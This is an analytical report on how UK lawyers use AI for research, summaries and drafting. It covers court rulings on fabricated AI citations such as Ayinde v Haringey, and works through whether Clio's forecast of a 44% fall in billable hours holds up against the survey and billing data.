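Lawyers use AI mainly to research the law, read documents and write first drafts. About three-quarters of UK lawyers now use it at least once a week, but only one in ten say they depend on it to do their job, and fewer than a third work somewhere that has made it part of ordinary operations. Most users say it saves them time, but how much is far less certain, because lawyers have to check what AI produces, and courts have begun to punish those who don't.

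### The main uses

Legal research is the most common use. In the mid-2026 LexisNexis survey, 69% of UK legal professionals used AI for legal research, 62% for summarising documents, and 53% each for drafting and document review, as Hilborne (2026) reported in *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*. In a larger January survey, described in LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work*, 66% used it for research and 51% for client-related drafting. Those respondents preferred specialist legal AI for research and formal drafting, and more often used general chatbots for internal work, where a mistake matters less.

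LexisNexis sells research tools, so its respondents may do more research with AI than most lawyers. According to MSP Channel, document review and analysis was the main use of AI in the Profitability in Law survey, and UK respondents used it more than those in other countries to summarise meetings and take notes. Lawyers in large commercial cases also use AI to manage the documents that each side must disclose to the other, as Sharp and Johnson (2025) note in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a High Court judgment mostly about the misuse of AI.

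Much of lawyers' everyday use of AI is more routine. Legal Futures' *The AI question law firms should answer before a client asks it* (2026) is a blog post by Vytenis Sakalas, whose company installs AI systems for law firms. He describes fee earners summarising bundles (the sets of documents prepared for a hearing), comparing contract clauses, drafting letters, and turning meeting notes into client updates. He writes that they often settle on Claude, a general assistant, because it can handle long documents and routine drafting. He adds that firms of 30 or 50 lawyers often find the price of specialist platforms hard to justify.

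AI has also increased the number of letters that lawyers receive. The law firm Dentons interviewed senior in-house lawyers at Irish and international companies, and virtually all of them raised the growing volume of complaints and correspondence, according to Legal Futures' *Growth in AI-generated legal correspondence "not about to level off"* (2026). Lawyers therefore spend some of the time they save by writing letters faster on answering the extra letters they receive. Most of the interviewees described AI as an assistant and had fully handed over only a few narrow tasks to it.

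### One small matter, step by step

Suppose a homeowner has paid £15,000 for a new kitchen to a builder who has abandoned the job halfway through, and she goes to a solicitor at a small firm. The hours below are invented to show how the saving arises, and a real case could differ considerably.

A solicitor can use an AI tool to transcribe an hour-long client meeting and turn it into a note, which saves half an hour of typing. She should read the note the same day, because it may later be the only evidence of what advice she gave, and a transcription error such as "fifty" for "fifteen" could cause trouble.

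The client then sends 200 pages of emails, texts and invoices. AI saves the most time here, since it can turn them into a chronology within minutes. But the chronology might omit the one email in which the client agreed to a delay, and a reader couldn't tell from the chronology alone, so the solicitor still has to read the important documents. She also needs a tool that keeps the client's information confidential, which a free public chatbot may not do.

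AI will quickly cite the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires traders to work with reasonable care and skill, and may add supporting court decisions. The solicitor has to check that each decision exists and read enough of it to see whether it helps her client. AI then drafts a letter to the builder, and she checks the dates and sums and looks for anything that concedes part of the claim.

The builder offers £6,000 to settle. Whether to accept depends on how much the client can bear to risk, whether the builder has any money, and how a judge might see the unfinished work. AI can help set out the options, but the assumed time saving in the table is zero for both the advice and the negotiation.

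| Step | Without AI | With AI, before checking | Checking | With AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting and note | 1.5 hours | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Documents and chronology | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Research | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Letter to the builder | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Advice and negotiation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 |

On these numbers, AI would save 6.4 hours if nobody checked its work, but proper checking by the solicitor would cut the saving by nearly half, to 3.3 hours.

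### Integration and dependence

Most firms have not got much beyond this kind of task-by-task use. Clio's figure for firms with AI embedded widely is 27%, close to the 29% of respondents in LexisNexis's mid-2026 survey who said AI was embedded in their organisation's strategy and operations. Another 43% said their organisation was experimenting but making slow progress, and 14% reported interest but little investment. The share who described AI as embedded ranged from 57% at large law firms to 13% at small firms and 3% at the Bar.

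That spread casts some doubt on Clio's interpretation of its results. Integration was the leading barrier in Clio's survey (37%), and mid-market firms named it more often than smaller practices (40% against 23%). Clio argues that smaller firms are often the most agile at changing how they work. But small firms may also report fewer integration problems because fewer of them have attempted it, and the LexisNexis figure of 13% supports that explanation.

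Poor integration uses up time in dull ways. Clio describes lawyers switching between applications and entering the same data into several tools. The solicitor in the kitchen dispute, if her chatbot had no link to the firm's case files, would have to export the emails, upload them, paste the finished letter back and save it in the right place. In its research on legal technology generally, Clio reports that more than half of lawyers in the UK and Australia lose at least 44 days a year to inefficient or overcomplicated systems. That is about a fifth of a working year, which sounds high. (The 44 is a number of days, and has no obvious connection with the forecast of a 44% fall in billable hours.)

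Far fewer lawyers depend on AI than use it. One in ten told LexisNexis that they now depended on it to do their jobs. The share was 15% at large firms, 13% in in-house teams, 9% at small firms and 6% at the Bar. By practice area, it was 14% among commercial and corporate lawyers, 5% in property, and 4% in personal injury and clinical negligence. About a third of respondents used AI every day, so even if all the dependent lawyers were daily users, roughly seven in ten daily users did not consider themselves dependent.

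Respondents judged for themselves whether they were "dependent" on AI, and people don't always know what they would miss. A lawyer who has stopped drafting from scratch might find it harder to go back than she expects. Of those surveyed, 52% worried about becoming too reliant on AI.

### What users say they gain

Of the active AI users Clio surveyed, 81% said AI helped them respond to clients more quickly and proactively, 78% said it let them handle more work, 77% said it improved the quality of their legal output, and 71% said it reduced the cost of each matter. In the Profitability in Law survey, about 79% of respondents in the UK and Ireland said AI saved their firm a moderate to significant amount of time.

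Answers like these are decent evidence that users find AI worth having, but poor evidence of how much it saves, since a lawyer who gains five minutes a week and one who gains a day can both truthfully report quicker responses. Only active users answered, so Clio's percentages leave out anyone who tried AI and gave it up. Some respondents were support staff or junior lawyers, who may never see what a matter costs the firm.

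Quality is the hardest of the four for lawyers to judge in their own work. A solicitor who hasn't noticed an invented case in her letter will think the letter is good. In the LexisNexis survey, 27% worried that the quality of their own work would decline.

None of these surveys measured the gain from AI directly, so their percentages can't be converted into hours saved. To do that, researchers would have to give the same task to lawyers with and without AI, time both groups, including any time spent checking the AI's output, and have someone mark the results without knowing who had used AI.

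Planning may partly explain why some firms are more satisfied with AI than others. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* found that 64% of professionals at law firms with a clear AI strategy said AI met or exceeded expectations, compared with 29% at firms without one. The cause could also run the other way, with firms writing strategies after they find AI useful.

### Errors, and who is in charge of AI

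Lawyers have become more worried about errors as they have used AI more. LexisNexis found that the share concerned about inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% in early 2024 to 83% in mid-2026. AI models improved a great deal over that period, but by the end of it more lawyers had used them, and more had read about colleagues in trouble with a judge.

Some firms are unclear about who should prevent the errors. Hilborne (2026) reported in *Law firms and in-house teams face "AI governance gap"* that 18% of the lawyers in the same survey saw no clear owner of AI governance where they worked. The IT team was the most common answer, at 38%, followed by risk and compliance at 34%. An IT team can control which tools lawyers use, but it probably can't tell whether a case supports an argument.

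Clio's finding that 17% of firms allow or encourage AI without a formal policy looks low beside this. But the Access Legal poll on unapproved tools suggests that having a policy doesn't ensure people follow it. Sakalas writes that a ban on public AI tools usually lasts about a month before lawyers start using them on their own phones. He sells an alternative to bans, but the pattern is believable.

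Lawyers who use AI can breach client confidentiality even when the AI's output is accurate. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to solicitors in England and Wales, cites a tribunal's remark that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. The client may then permanently lose legal privilege, the right to withhold communications with a lawyer from an opponent.

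### The Ayinde ruling

The High Court gave its leading judgment on AI and false citations on 6 June 2025. It dealt with two unrelated cases in which lawyers had relied on decisions that do not exist.

Frederick Ayinde was challenging Haringey council in London for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him and instructed a pupil (trainee) barrister. In her written grounds, she cited five non-existent cases, one with the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide accommodation during such a review, when it only allows them to.

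The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he couldn't find the cases. The law centre's paralegal repeatedly asked the barrister for copies and never received them. In March the law centre sent the council a reply, drafted by the barrister, that referred to "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. The supervising solicitor had asked only for "me" and "I" to be changed to "we" in the draft. In April a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

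The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court did not decide whether she had used it. Sharp and Johnson saw two possibilities: she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and given untruthful evidence about it. Either would be contempt of court. They chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the court could not use them to examine the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred her and the solicitor to their respective regulators, and found that the paralegal had done nothing wrong.

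In the other, much larger claim, Hamad Al-Haroun was seeking £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. A court assistant listed 45 citations supporting one of his applications, and 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or support the point they were cited for. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge considering the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail, but it referred him to his regulator too.

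Sharp and Johnson held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. A court can respond to a breach with public criticism, costs orders or proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. In the worst cases, it can refer a lawyer to the police. The judges also warned managing partners and heads of chambers that courts would ask what they had done to prevent misuse, because guidance alone had not been enough.

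### What courts and regulators have done since

False citations have kept appearing. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 entries by October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). Lawyers or law firm teams account for 18% of the entries and people representing themselves for 64%. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases and does not cover Ireland. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. His count can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many accurate court documents people have prepared with it.

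Large firms with their own tools have been caught as well. In March 2026, the judge hearing a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases asked the international firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to make part of the order. The firm answered by quoting a rule. Mullen (2026), the judge in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, looked the rule up on the government's legislation website and found that it contained nothing of the sort. When he asked for an explanation, the firm wrote that it had not intended the wording as a direct quotation.

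AI also generated that letter, the Law Gazette reported, and the judge found that a junior lawyer seemed to have "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process". He publicly admonished the firm and two senior lawyers who had failed to supervise. The firm was piloting the tool, according to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*, so a ban on unapproved chatbots would not have helped. The firm could have looked up the rule in a few minutes. Instead, the judge ordered witness statements and a hearing, and the clients ended up with new solicitors.

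This can happen in small cases too. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) concerns a small claim about the return of goods. The judge called a separate hearing over incorrect citations in three documents from a party's former solicitors.

In September the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decided its first case involving AI hallucinations, or false output presented as fact. It struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used AI to write his defence to another charge, as Rose (2026) reported in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. The original charge concerned his criminal conviction for employing a client who had no right to work. When the regulator's barrister pointed out the errors in his defence, the lawyer admitted using AI in a reply that was also drafted with AI and contained more false material. The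 tribunal said it would have struck him off for either offence.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. It expanded its supervision guidance in June to cover AI, New Law Journal reported, and published its warning notice in August. Under the notice, firms can choose their own methods but must have effective systems and controls, and supervisors may be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. A firm that encourages AI use but has no policy would find it hard to show it had met that standard.

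The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, recommended in October that people declare to the court any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Under the Council's interim proposals, lawyers would not have to declare AI use in legal arguments as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*.

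### Why checking reduces the time saved

AI's errors look like its correct answers, so if one citation in fifty is false, the lawyer has to check all fifty to find it. A more accurate tool will leave her fewer errors to correct, but it won't save her much checking until she can trust it enough to skip some.

A lawyer can check that a case exists in about a minute, but checking that it supports the argument means reading it, which was already a large part of legal research. In the Al-Haroun case, a quick search for each name would have exposed the 18 fictitious decisions, but it would not have shown that many of the other 27 were also useless. Checking all 45 properly, at ten minutes each, would take seven and a half hours. In the LexisNexis survey, 81% of respondents felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources. Tools that link each statement to its source make checking quicker,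 though the lawyer still has to follow the links.

Only 9% of those respondents worried that AI would give them more work to review. Checking may be less of a burden than it looks, or many lawyers may check less than Sharp and Johnson require.

Checking also tends to move work to more expensive people. Suppose AI saves a trainee two hours of research at £150 an hour, but a partner at £400 an hour then spends an extra half hour checking the result. The firm saves an hour and a half overall, but the partner's time reduces the £300 saving to £100.

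## Where does the 44% come from, and what would have to happen for it to come true?

The source of the 44% has not been traced, so it is safest to treat the figure as an upper limit. Clio's published research gives 74% as the share of billable work that AI could automate, and also quotes a 44% figure from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Neither is a forecast for the UK and Ireland. For billable hours to fall by 44%, lawyers would have to use AI for nearly all the work that suits it, save most of the time that work takes, and spend very little of the saved time checking the results.

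### An untraced number

The press coverage doesn't make clear which country or period the 44% covers, or whether Clio based the figure on hours, tasks or revenue. The full April report could contain a calculation that the press release leaves out, but the themes Clio advertises for it (poorly used technology, disclosure to clients and long working hours) don't suggest a forecast of hours.

In July 2026, Clio's article on the future of hourly billing still said that AI could automate up to 74% of billable work. If the company moved to 44% in October, it had either changed its method or begun measuring something else. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the 44% estimates hours lost, which could well be lower than the share of work AI could automate.

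### The Goldman Sachs estimate

Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 44% of work tasks in the legal industry. Clio's *2024 Legal Trends Report* cites this estimate, so Clio knew of it. According to Clio, the bank used O*NET, a US database with standard descriptions of almost 1,000 occupations, and judged how far AI could automate each occupation from its general activities. The estimate therefore covers tasks in American jobs, not hours billed in the UK or Ireland.

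The only evidence that the October figure is the Goldman Sachs figure relabelled is that the numbers match, which could be a coincidence. The same 2024 report also gives 44% as the share of lawyers unsure about using AI in future who said they don't trust it. Clio had also tried to improve on the bank's method and reached a different answer, so it would be a little odd for the company to go back to the old one.

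Figures like these change meaning as people repeat them. Clio reported that 81% of administrative assistants' hourly work could potentially be automated, and City AM described this to British readers as 81% of "administrative billable hours". Clio itself brought its American result to the UK in *74% of hourly legal work can be automated*, an article for Legal Futures. The 44% may have changed in a similar way, but only the original statement could show whether it did.

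### How Clio reached 74% in 2024

Clio's 2024 analysis is the only published account of how the company has estimated AI's effect on billable work. It used American data and started with the work activities that O*NET lists for legal jobs. A language model scored each activity from 0% (AI can do none of it) to 100% (AI can do all of it) and gave a reason for each score. Clio's researchers used the reasons to check and refine the results. They then sorted more than 7 million time entries into the same activities. Each entry records what a lawyer did and for how long.

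The overall result was 74%, with 57% for lawyers, 69% for paralegals and 81% for administrative assistants. Clio told readers to interpret the score as time, so a ten-hour task with a score of 50% would become five billable hours. But nobody timed lawyers at work. The scores are estimates of what AI could do, made by a model that Clio names as ChatGPT-4. Clio, which was selling AI, reviewed them.

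The 74% is also hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the report. If lawyers, paralegals and administrative assistants did all the billable work, the assistants would have to do at least 42% of it for the average to reach 74%, which is very unlikely in a law firm.

The scores by activity lead to a similar problem. The three most automatable activities were recording, getting and analysing information, which made up 66% of hourly billable work. Clio's revenue figures imply an average score of about 75% for them. Consultation and advice made up another 15% of the work and scored 23%, while developing objectives and strategies made up 1% and scored 20%. Even if the remaining 18% also scored about 75%, the overall average would be about 67%.

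Clio may have weighted the activities in a way it didn't explain. If it counted time entries, the result would be a poor measure of hours, because a six-minute email and a six-hour hearing each count as one entry. For example, if a solicitor's day consisted of eight six-minute emails and two three-hour negotiations, and AI could write all the emails, it could handle 80% of her entries but only 12% of her time, or 48 minutes of a day of nearly seven hours.

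The effect on revenue also depends on whose hours are saved, since firms charge more for some people's time than for others'. In New York, Clio's customers charged an average of $398 for a lawyer's hour and $223 for a non-lawyer's. An hour saved on an assistant's filing therefore takes much less off the bill than an hour saved on a lawyer's drafting.

Clio calculated that the three most automatable activities brought in at least $36,000 a year per lawyer, and that AI put $27,000 of this at risk for a lawyer who kept billing by the hour. At $300 an hour, a fairly typical rate in Clio's state-by-state figures, $27,000 is 90 hours a year. The average lawyer in the report recorded just under three billable hours a day, or about 680 over 230 working days. Ninety hours would be 13% of that, so the study that produced the 74% can also support a smaller fall, and this smaller result is the one Clio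 expressed in dollars.

### A formula for the fall in hours

The effect of AI on a fixed amount of legal work depends on four things:

**Fall in billable hours = (share of time in suitable tasks × time saved on them × share of that work actually done with AI) − checking time**

Suitable tasks are those where AI can do a useful part of the work, such as research, summaries and first drafts. The time saved is measured before anyone checks the output, and checking time is a percentage of the original hours. The formula assumes that lawyers bill only for time they spend, as the Law Society tells solicitors to do. Clio notes that the American Bar Association has told American lawyers the same.

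The table applies the formula to 1,000 hours of work in two made-up cases, one chosen to reach 44% and one with more modest assumptions. The last column scales up the invented kitchen dispute from earlier.

| | High case | Low case | Kitchen dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours before AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours in suitable tasks | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Hours of that work done with AI | 600 | 300 | 800 |
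| Hours saved before checking | 480 | 120 | 640 |
| Hours added by checking | 40 | 20 | 310 |
| Hours after AI | 560 | 900 | 670 |
| Fall in billable hours | 44% | 10% | 33% |

The 44% is the high case, which assumes that 60% of lawyers' time is spent on tasks suitable for AI, that AI saves 80% of that time, and that lawyers use it on every such task. That gives 60% × 80% × 100% = 48%, or 44% after subtracting 4 percentage points for checking. In the low case, AI saves 40% of the time and lawyers use it for half of the suitable work. That gives 60% × 40% × 50% = 12%, or 10% after subtracting 2 points for checking.

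The high case depends heavily on the 4 points deducted for checking, which equal five minutes for every hour that AI saves. The solicitor in the kitchen dispute needed about 29 minutes of checking per hour saved. At her rate, the high case would produce a fall of about 25% rather than 44%.

Lawyers are also far from using AI for every suitable task. In the survey reported by MSP Channel, 31% of UK respondents used AI daily or as a core part of their work. That is a share of people rather than of work, but if lawyers used AI for 31% of suitable work, the high case would fall to about 14%.

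Other combinations also give 44%. Clio's score of 57% for lawyers already combines the first two terms of the formula, since it is meant to show how much of the time AI would remove. If lawyers used AI for all their work, subtracting 13 percentage points for checking would give 44%. They would also reach 44% if they used AI for about 77% of their work and did no checking. Nothing suggests that Clio did either calculation, and several others would give the same result.

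Lawyers' expectations give the low case some support. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software, found in 2025 that lawyers expected AI to save them an average of 190 hours a year. That is about 10% of working time over a year of 230 eight-hour days. If all of those hours came from billable work, a lawyer who records only 680 billable hours a year would record 28% fewer. But these are expected savings, and some would probably come from administration that clients aren't billed for.

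### What "up to" conceals

A claim that hours could fall by "up to" 44% can be true even if most firms see almost no change. If hours fell by 44%, 10%, 5% and 0% at four firms and rose by 3% at a fifth, the average fall would be about 11%. The 44% might describe the most affected firm, the most affected type of work, or an average firm under the most favourable assumptions. Each possibility would have very different implications for a managing partner deciding how many trainees to hire.

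The effect on firms also depends on how quickly the fall happens. A 44% fall within two years would force many firms to cut staff or reprice nearly all their work. If it were spread evenly over 15 years, the fall would be less than 4% a year, and firms could absorb much of it as people retired.

It is also unclear whether the 44% applies to the hours on each matter or to the hours across the whole firm. If AI cut the hours on every matter by 44%, a firm would need 79% more matters to record as many hours as before (1 ÷ 0.56 = 1.79). After a 10% cut, it would need only 11% more. Lower prices might bring in some of the new clients. Clio cites a World Justice Project estimate that people deal with 77% of legal problems without professional help. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) reports that Clio's own American research has so far found AI raising billable hours.

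A firm could also lose a great many hours without its lawyers getting any faster if clients stop sending it work, which the formula leaves out. Harris-Davison reported in October on an HSBC survey of 100 UK law firms, in which 60% said that clients bringing more work in-house was driving disruption. David Beech, chief executive of the law firm Knights, said that some clients may be using AI tools that their law firms had recommended or developed.

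Clients also don't pay for every hour that a lawyer records. Clio reports that in 2025 law firms billed an average of 88% of their billable work, and wrote off much of the rest because it had taken too long. If AI removed only the hours that a firm would have written off anyway, recorded hours could fall by 12% without changing the client's bill.

If a firm earns half its fees from hourly work, a 44% fall in hours would reduce its total fees by 22%, assuming rates and the number of matters stayed the same. According to Clio's American report, more than 80% of law firm revenue came from hourly work. The 32% that Clio found for the UK and Ireland in April is a share of matters, not revenue, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but an American estimate of revenue at risk would probably be too high for British and Irish firms.

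### Could better models make the high figure realistic?

Savings far above 44% are already believable on individual tasks. Amitabh Lal Das, chief legal officer of Hyundai Motor India, said in August that AI could do an associate's seven-hour task in ten minutes, which would save about 98% of the time, according to Thyagarajan's *Law firms should bill fewer hours*. Das buys legal services and would like to pay less for them, but people inside law firms make similar claims. An operations manager at an American employment firm told Clio that staff could complete ten hours of work in ten minutes.

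Better models could raise every term in the formula. Goldman Sachs made its estimate in 2023, and Clio scored its activities in 2024 with a model that is now several generations old. AI may now be useful for some of the advice and strategy work that scored poorly then. If 75% of lawyers' time were in suitable tasks, AI saved 80% of that time, and lawyers used AI for 85% of those tasks, the gross saving would be 51%. Checking the output could then take up 7 percentage points and still leave a saving of 44%. Lawyers would be more likely to use AI this widely if it were built into the software that holds their case files.

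Lawyers might also check less as the tools become more accurate. They don't recheck the addition in every spreadsheet, and they could trust AI in the same way for routine work such as putting documents in date order. Less checking seems to me the most important assumption behind any large fall in hours, and the one with the least evidence.

Savings on whole files tend to be much smaller than savings on single tasks. The owner of a small American business law firm, who had clearly embraced AI, told Clio that he uses it to cut three-hour files to two hours, a 33% reduction. A 44% reduction would cut them to about an hour and 40 minutes.

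Evidence from the wider economy is even less encouraging. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey of 25,000 UK employees, in which most used AI at work but a majority saw only very small gains. Lawyers may well do better because they spend so much of their time reading and writing. But a lawyer who saves an hour on a draft can easily spend it improving the draft, especially if the client pays by the hour.

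Liability also gives firms a reason to keep checking AI's work after the tools improve. A solicitor who skips an hour's checking in the kitchen dispute might save her client £200, but an error in the papers could cost the client a £15,000 claim and leave the firm to pay for it. Bhavisa Patel, who directs technology products at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told LexisNexis that no firm wants a reputation for using AI badly, and that lost confidence can be very hard to rebuild. Clio writes that AI moves lawyers' time from preparation towards strategy, verification and oversight. Firms would therefore still bill some of the hours saved on drafting, but for these other tasks.

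Clients also want some of their lawyer's time. They may need to hear unwelcome advice twice before they accept it, and a frightened client in a divorce isn't likely to want a shorter meeting. Hearings and negotiations last as long as the other participants need them to. If a litigator spends 20% of her billable hours on such meetings, hearings and negotiations, and AI can't shorten them, she would have to cut the rest of her hours by 55% to reduce the total by 44%.

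## Have billable hours fallen so far?

Billable hours apparently haven't fallen so far. Clio's records show that American lawyers log more billable time than they did a year or a decade ago, and other American data mostly show the same trend. There is less evidence from the UK and Ireland, because the surveys by Clio and the accountants Crowe cover fees and workloads but don't count hours.

### Clio's count of hours

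Clio tracks hours through the utilisation rate, the share of an eight-hour day that a lawyer records as billable. According to Clio's web page for the October report, the rate rose from 28% in 2016 to 39% in 2025, and is projected to reach 42% in 2026.

| Year | Utilisation rate | Billable hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28% | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 39% | 3.1 |
| 2026 (projected) | 42% | 3.4 |
| 2026 projection, less 44% | 24% | 1.9 |

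The last row shows a hypothetical fall of 44%, which would reverse the whole increase since 2016 and take roughly another 20 minutes off the day.

Clio published its 2026 projection with at least two months of the year left. The projected rise of three percentage points in a year is also steep compared with the average of about 1.2 a year since 2016. But even if Clio is too optimistic, the rate could easily finish the year above 39%.

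Eriksson reported from the same study that lawyers now record 53% more billable work than in 2026, which must be a misprint, probably for 2016. A rise from 28% to 42% is an increase of 50%, but both rates are rounded, and a 2016 rate of 27.5% would make the increase 53%. Clio's web page doesn't mention the 53%, so the base year is an inference.

Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) covers only paying subscribers in the United States, and the company very probably used the same kind of sample in 2026. Its customers also change over time, so some of the rise could come from busier firms signing up, without any lawyer working differently. Rates also vary widely by state. In Clio's tables, lawyers in Arkansas record 29% of the day as billable and lawyers in Nebraska 46%, a wider gap than the whole rise since 2016. The American average is therefore weak evidence about lawyers in the UK and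 Ireland.

AI can't explain most of the increase either. In Clio's 2024 report, the average lawyer was already recording just under three hours a day, so about two-thirds of the projected rise had happened by then. Only 19% of the legal professionals Clio surveyed in 2023 used AI.

Even 3.4 hours a day looks low beside big City firms' targets of nearly eight. Many of Clio's customers are solo or small firms, whose lawyers spend part of the day finding clients and doing the accounts. They may also not record the time they spend on fixed-fee work.

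### Other American figures

8am, a Clio competitor that owns the practice management software MyCase, compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025 at more than 60,000 mostly American firms. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* that solo firms recorded nearly 9% more hours. They billed 69% of those hours, down from 70% a year earlier, so billed hours still rose by about 7%. 8am defines a solo firm as one with a single employee, so hiring is unlikely to explain the increase.

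Firms with 11 or more employees recorded slightly fewer hours but billed nearly 12% more, because they invoiced 49% of their recorded time, up from 44%. (This 44% is unrelated to Clio's.) The small drop in recorded hours is the only one in the figures Ambrogi gives, and it could have many causes besides AI.

Hours have grown at larger firms as well. Thomson Reuters' *2026 State of the US Legal Market* draws on 184 American firms and defines demand as total billable hours worked. Thomson Reuters' *The $2,000 hour problem* reports that demand grew by nearly 5% at midsize firms in late 2025, while the largest firms struggled to reach 2%. Clients were moving work from firms that charged more than $1,000 an hour to firms that charged around $600. Law firms increased their technology spending by 9.7% in 2025, so hours were growing while firms were buying AI.

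Revenue has grown faster than hours. Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the growth to record gains in billing rates, strong demand and higher productivity. In surveys of American law firms, productivity usually means billable hours per lawyer.

AI could still be reducing hours in all these firms. If clients needed much more legal work in 2025 and 2026 for other reasons, hours might have grown even faster without AI. In Clio's 2025 survey, one in five of the people who used AI widely said it was making their billable targets harder to meet, which is some sign that it reduces hours.

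### How hours can rise while tasks get faster

The simplest explanation is that lawyers take on more cases. But a firm would need 79% more cases to offset a 44% cut in the hours each one takes. Clio reported in 2025 that the average timekeeper (anyone who records time) was working 25% more cases than in 2016. At that pace, 79% growth would take more than 20 years.

Some lawyers already can't find enough work to fill the time they save. A solo family lawyer in Minnesota told Clio that cases now took much less time, and that ten times as much work would be possible with enough clients. Without enough clients, the lawyer said, "I just have less to do." That lawyer's billable hours have presumably fallen, and many others could easily be in the same position without it showing in an average.

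The time spent on each case doesn't seem to have fallen overall, though. In Clio's 2025 report, lawyers recorded 36% more billable hours a day than in 2016. Spread over 25% more cases, that is about 9% more hours per case. The comparison is rough because the hours cover only lawyers, while the cases cover all timekeepers, including paralegals.

Better recording could account for some of the extra time. Suppose a lawyer records 3.1 hours a day but forgets to log a few short calls and emails. If her software records another quarter of an hour, her utilisation rate rises from 39% to 42%, though she has done no more work. Clio lists automatic time tracking among the uses of its AI.

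Firms have also become better at getting paid for the hours they record. Clio calculates that firms collected payment for an average of 1.5 hours per lawyer per day in 2016 and 2.4 hours in the 2025 report. That is a 60% increase, though Clio describes it as nearly double.

Unpaid administration probably leaves the most room for growth, though this too depends on having enough clients. A lawyer who bills 3.1 hours of an eight-hour day has 4.9 hours left for everything else. If AI cuts the time she needs for billable tasks by 10% and for the rest by 20%, it frees about 1.3 hours a day. If she fills half of that with new billable work, she will record 3.4 billable hours, even though every task takes her less time. Clio says smaller firms in particular have grown by cutting administration, and expects AI to help them cut more.

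AI may also add billable hours, because lawyers who charge by time can bill for checking its citations and for reading and answering the letters that other people now write with it. Neither Clio nor 8am counts this work separately, so any estimate of how much it adds is a guess. Lawyers may also be working longer days, which would raise the utilisation rate because Clio always divides by eight hours.

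### Has AI raised revenue?

In October, Clio reported that 64% of legal professionals at firms using AI said it had a positive effect on revenue, up from 36% in 2025. Much of the increase could come from people who were undecided in 2025, when 32% said it was too early to tell and 16% had seen no effect. If the undecided had split in the same proportions as the people who had already answered one way or the other, the positive share would have reached about 58% without anyone changing their mind.

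The respondents were also giving an opinion, and of the 1,702 people in the 2025 American survey, 1,202 were Clio's own customers.

Small firms report much less benefit from AI than larger ones. In Clio's Canadian survey, 66% of respondents said AI had improved revenue, including 71% at firms with 20 or more employees and 47% at smaller firms (Hendry, 2026, *Canadian law firms are using AI, but are they using it well?*). For those two groups to average 66%, about four in five respondents must have worked at the larger firms, so the overall figure mostly describes those firms. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms were using AI for legal work, but fewer than 33% had increased their revenue with it.

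Luke Slan, who runs Clio's Canadian business, told Hendry that small firms need to stop treating AI as "a personal productivity hack" and build it into how the firm works. That may help, but a sole practitioner with too few clients won't earn more by finishing early.

Clio also compares firms' actual revenue. Firms using its AI record 8.1% more per responsible lawyer, or roughly $1,800 a month, than "comparable firms" that don't use it. A responsible lawyer is the one who oversees a matter, and the figure counts everything the firm earns on that matter, including from other people's time. This is better evidence than an opinion poll, but Clio doesn't say on its web page what makes the firms comparable.

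Revenue per lawyer varies widely with firm size. In 2024, the average per responsible lawyer ranged from about $138,000 at solo firms to $492,000 at firms with 20 or more employees, according to Clio. Suppose every firm had one responsible lawyer, and half the firms without AI had two to four employees while the other half had five to 19. If one-third of the firms using AI were in the smaller group and two-thirds in the larger, they would average about 8% more revenue per responsible lawyer even if AI had no effect. Clio may well have matched firms by size to avoid this, but it would also need to account for location, type of work and how fast each firm was already growing.

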